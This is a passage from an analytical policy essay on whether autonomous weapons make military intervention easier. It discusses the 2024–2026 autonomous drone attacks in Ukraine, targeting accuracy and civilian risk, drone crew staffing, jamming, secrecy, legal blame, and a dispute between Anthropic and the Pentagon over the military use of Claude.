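Removing danger to the attacker's own people can lower the threshold for an invasion much more than the threshold for strikes. In the earlier example, the strikes cost 1 and succeeded one time in ten, and the invasion cost 10 and succeeded half the time. Suppose this danger accounts for 0.1 of the cost of the strikes and 7 of the cost of the invasion. If machines fight as well as soldiers, removing it lowers the threshold for strikes from 10 to 9 and the threshold for an invasion from 20 to 6. If a machine invasion succeeded only one time in five, its threshold would be 15.

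### Raids and occupations

Most of the deaths that machines could prevent come after an invasion. About 4,400 American service members died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, fewer than 150 of them before President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003. An army of machines that captured Baghdad and then handed it to soldiers would have saved few American lives.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. People steered all the machines remotely. The machines cleared mines and fired on and destroyed Russian positions, but the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines instead of staying to hold the ground.

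In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, launched an "Army of Robots". He wants to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Neither deadline has passed, and Fedorov has an incentive to be optimistic about a programme he is promoting.

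Remote control protects operators less on the ground than in the air. Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*, shows a machine-gun robot whose operator works from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away. The operator is safer there than holding the gun, but still well within artillery range. Hills and buildings block radio signals at ground level, which keeps operators close. A robot that could fight without a link would let them leave, so autonomy could reduce casualties among them. It can't do the same for a Reaper crew in Nevada, who are already far from the fighting.

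A robot may be able to guard a bridge, but it can't yet do the other work of an occupation, such as questioning residents, searching homes, settling disputes and judging whether an informer is telling the truth or pursuing a grudge. A strong state can avoid occupation by leaving a local government in place and threatening it, as the United States did in Venezuela. Machines that could repeat the Venezuela raid without risking soldiers would therefore lower the threshold for intervention, even if they could never govern.

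### Two attacks in Ukraine

The first known deaths from AI drones that chose their own targets reportedly date from 2024. The story became public only on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to attack whatever targets they found. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

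Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology, and the German broadcaster ntv treated the story as a manufacturer's claim in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). Nobody watched the attack itself. The success rate is also unknown, because Kokhanovskyy did not say how many soldiers and vehicles were in the area or how many of the ten drones hit anything. The reports describe a one-off test, which fits what CSIS learned from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who said people were still making the decisions to attack. Ukraine bans drones from selecting human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, but by June 2026 officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban.

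The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones flying with it was transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. It held terrain images that could keep the drone on course and code indicating what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

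The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone to a particular place. There, it apparently looked for something like propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The software may therefore have identified the right tanks but killed three people because it flew the drone badly.

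All the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine dates Russia's tests in the city to May 2026. According to Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing drones that select targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from them.

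The two attacks are evidence that autonomous weapons built from cheap parts can work. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years before either one, so the attacks can't show whether such weapons make a government more willing to start a war.

### Accuracy away from the front line

Autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS. The drone no longer depends on a skilled pilot or a clear signal in the last stretch of its flight. But a person has usually chosen the target already, and success means landing within a "reasonable radius" of it. The figures therefore measure only how well drones reach a target. There is no comparable public figure for drones that choose their own targets.

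Software can now recognise military equipment from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in good conditions. It still has trouble with camouflaged or fast-moving targets, and its makers must keep retraining it as the enemy changes its disguises.

A drone's good record at the front would not necessarily be repeated in an intervention, because there are few civilians at the front. Suppose a drone recognises 95 per cent of military lorries and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones. Near the front it might find 100 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, and almost all its attacks would be on military lorries. In a foreign city with 10 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it would attack about 10 military lorries and 20 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its attacks would be on civilian lorries.

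The precision of American drone strikes also owes much to the crews, who can watch a house for hours, ask an analyst about a vehicle and call off a strike when a child walks into view. Crews still killed people they had wrongly taken for militants, but nobody can call off a strike by a drone without a link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones fly without contact, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. This makes their errors hard to correct and easy to deny.

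A strong state could avoid some of these problems by keeping a communications link and a human supervisor, especially against an opponent that can't jam the signal. It could also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that civilians don't own, such as military radars. Either choice would give up part of what autonomy offers. Supervising every drone would bring back the staffing problem, and a weapon that attacks only radars is little use against militants in a market town.

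### Crews and the size of a campaign

Keeping one remotely piloted drone over an area around the clock takes many people. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes crews of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. In November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews for each "combat line", roughly one continuous patrol, according to GAO's *Air Force*. Three eight-hour shifts a day make 21 shifts a week, which would take at least four or five crews working five shifts each, before allowing for leave or training. Ten crews are 20 of the roughly 170 people behind one Predator or Reaper patrol, an older figure that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* also gives.

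The Air Force flew 33 combat lines, or patrols, in 2008, according to Air Force Times (2020). At 170 people per patrol, that requires about 5,600 people, including 660 crew members at the 2015 minimum of 20 per patrol. A hundred patrols would require 17,000 people.

Removing the pilots and sensor operators would cut these staff by only about 12 per cent, a rough estimate because the two staffing figures come from different years. Many of the others study images. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk needed about 260 people, some 160 of them imagery analysts. The limit on numbers therefore loosens much more when software also does the analysts' work. The Maven system has begun to do this, though people still approve each strike. Expendable drones would reduce staffing further, since nobody has to land or repair them.

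Autonomy makes the biggest difference when an attacker wants to hit many places at about the same time. Steering 100 drones by remote control onto 100 targets within an hour would take up to 100 pilots and 100 working links. If a team of five could launch ten autonomous drones in that hour, 50 people could launch all 100. But somebody would still have to find out roughly where the targets were, and Reaper crews spend most of their time doing that.

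GAO found that the Air Force had employed fewer drone pilots and sensor operators than it was authorised to since fiscal year 2016, and that units had been in a constant surge since 2007. The training course had grown from 49 days to 83, and the training unit lacked instructors. The Air Force kept flying by working its crews hard, so the shortage did not stop presidents from ordering strikes, but a new patrol over Somalia might have required giving up one over Afghanistan. If autonomy removed that trade-off, governments would find it easier to go after targets they had considered too minor to assign a crew to.

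### Price, jamming and bases

An autonomous drone can cost more than a remotely piloted one but less per target destroyed. CSIS reports that with autonomous navigation, Ukrainian forces can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Even if each autonomous drone cost four times as much, destroying a target would cost no more. Autonomy saves this many drones because jamming and hastily trained pilots cause many remotely piloted ones to fail. Reapers over Somalia face less of both problems, so savings there would have to come from a cheaper aircraft, which would probably carry less and stay up for a shorter time.

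Jamming is one of the few defences that a poor state can afford. It cuts the link between a drone and its crew, so it does not work against a drone that operates without that link. Autonomy therefore takes this defence away from poor states, although it makes less difference against militants who could not jam drones anyway.

Neighbouring countries can obstruct a drone campaign by refusing to host it. In 2024 Niger's military rulers made the United States leave a drone base at Agadez that had cost more than $100 million. An expendable drone reduces this dependence because it can use all its fuel on the way out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the range of the uncrewed Valkyrie as 3,000 miles, so it could strike no more than 1,500 miles away if it had to return to its base. But cruise missiles have made one-way flights from ships for decades. Autonomy adds the ability to search for a target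 that may have moved since launch.

### Refusal, leaks and blame

When fewer people take part in an operation, fewer could refuse an order or reveal the operation. Suppose each participant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then 16 per cent with 170 participants and 2 per cent with 20. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect covert campaigns to become easier to hide for this reason.

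Past cases suggest that removing pilots would have only a modest effect on the threshold. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots signed a letter refusing to take part in air attacks on Palestinian population centres, and Israel continued the attacks with other pilots. Many of the people who could expose a campaign are not pilots. Daniel Hale, who went to prison for leaking secret documents about American drone strikes, was an intelligence analyst. A manufacturer revealed Ukraine's 2024 test. Autonomous weapons still need designers, planners and lawyers, and the people under attack can also speak out.

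Commercial parts make a drone harder to trace. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Nvidia computer in the Molniya is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. Yet wreckage can reveal a lot, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the computer was unencrypted, and a weak state under attack usually has few suspects anyway.

Intent may be easier to deny than involvement. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Russian operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim, but international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Other lawyers hold that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for what it does. Whether voters would accept a malfunction as an excuse is still untested.

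### Whether aggression becomes easier

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to lead to more wars against weaker states, mainly because leaders who lose fewer soldiers face less opposition at home. They add that with few soldiers or journalists present, the public learns less about what the machines do. They assume that machines would cause no more civilian deaths than human forces do, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They draw on other people's research for the steps of their argument and do not test those steps themselves.

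The claim about casualties matters mainly for ground war, so much of the argument depends on robots that can do the work of infantry. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought it might take five to ten years for autonomous weapons to become central to warfare.

There is good evidence that people support an operation more when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk, but that evidence comes from comparing crewed and uncrewed weapons. The role of fuel prices in the Republicans' defeat also suggests that casualties are only one source of opposition.

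The least certain step in the argument is that weaker opposition would lead to more wars. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose and fell as presidents changed the rules, while the weapons stayed much the same. Autonomous weapons would make intervention easier for a president who already wanted it, but they would not create that desire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that, over the past century, dominance in a new military technology has not always brought stability and has sometimes increased low-level conflict and terrorism. That is hard to attribute to the technology alone, because a dominant power also has fewer rivals to restrain it.

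Secrecy about autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for intervention for reasons that have little to do with casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that when few outsiders can assess the weapons, leaders may overestimate what they can do. A leader who overestimates the chance of success may intervene over stakes too small to justify the risk.

They expect weaker opponents to turn to terrorism and assassination. This somewhat weakens the prediction of more wars, because the threat of such attacks should deter leaders unless they underestimate it or don't expect to bear the consequences.

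Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that governments keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield and never field all-machine formations. This would preserve the restraint the researchers fear losing. But governments would have to expose soldiers to avoidable danger, and the leaders most tempted by an easy war would be the least willing to comply. The rule would also be stricter than current practice for air strikes, which often take place with no friendly soldiers nearby.

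### Cheap weapons in weaker hands

Weaker states can get autonomous weapons too, which could increase an attacker's losses. By 2023 there were at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles and then crashes into its target, in 16 countries. These weapons don't need powerful computers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an Nvidia module, of the kind used in advanced drones, that performs 100 trillion operations a second. American export limits at the time began at 4,800 trillion. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. According to CSIS, operators can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

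An intervention depends on ships and bases, which are obvious targets. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such software could help a much smaller navy. The Iranian drone strike that killed American soldiers in Kuwait showed that an intervener can lose people at its bases while its aircraft go almost unharmed. Drones unaffected by jamming would make those bases harder to protect.

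Small drones can reach a strong state's homeland. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in lorries and launched them at bombers on air bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the border. The operation took more than a year to prepare and required an intelligence service able to work inside Russia.

Few weak states could do the same. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and it has the engineers, foreign money and daily combat experience to improve them. Even so, the AI-enhanced drones its forces began buying that year numbered only 10,000. A state like Somalia would depend on what foreign suppliers were willing to sell or give it, as the Houthis have depended on Iran. Autonomous weapons may therefore protect medium-sized states that prepare, while the poorest remain exposed. Interventions would then shift towards the states least able to resist them.

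Air defence guns and missiles destroy drones whether or not anyone is steering them, so an attacker using autonomous drones still has to send large numbers and can run out. YAC News reports that Russia fired 655 drones at Ukraine in three nights in September 2026, or about 218 a night. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 would last about 46 days. Russia has kept up such attacks for years without making Ukraine give in, so being able to send many drones does not guarantee a political result.

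### Who can still say no

A member of a Reaper crew can refuse to fire. When the weapon selects the target, restraint has to come earlier, from the people who write the rules, approve the weapon or supply its software.

In the United States the rules come mostly from the executive branch. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the decision-making loop, whereas France maintains that one must remain there, Al-Monitor reports. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. Because the directive is internal policy, a president can replace it without asking Congress. It can therefore slow down a reluctant administration or a careless programme office, but it can do little to restrain a president who wants the weapons.

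Anthropic, the supplier of Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

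A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the government can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere. For a while, that may be true of the large models that help plan a campaign, which only a few companies can build. It is much less true of the software that guides a drone to its target. Ukrainian engineers build theirs largely from open-source vision models, as CSIS found, and run it on small, inexpensive chips.
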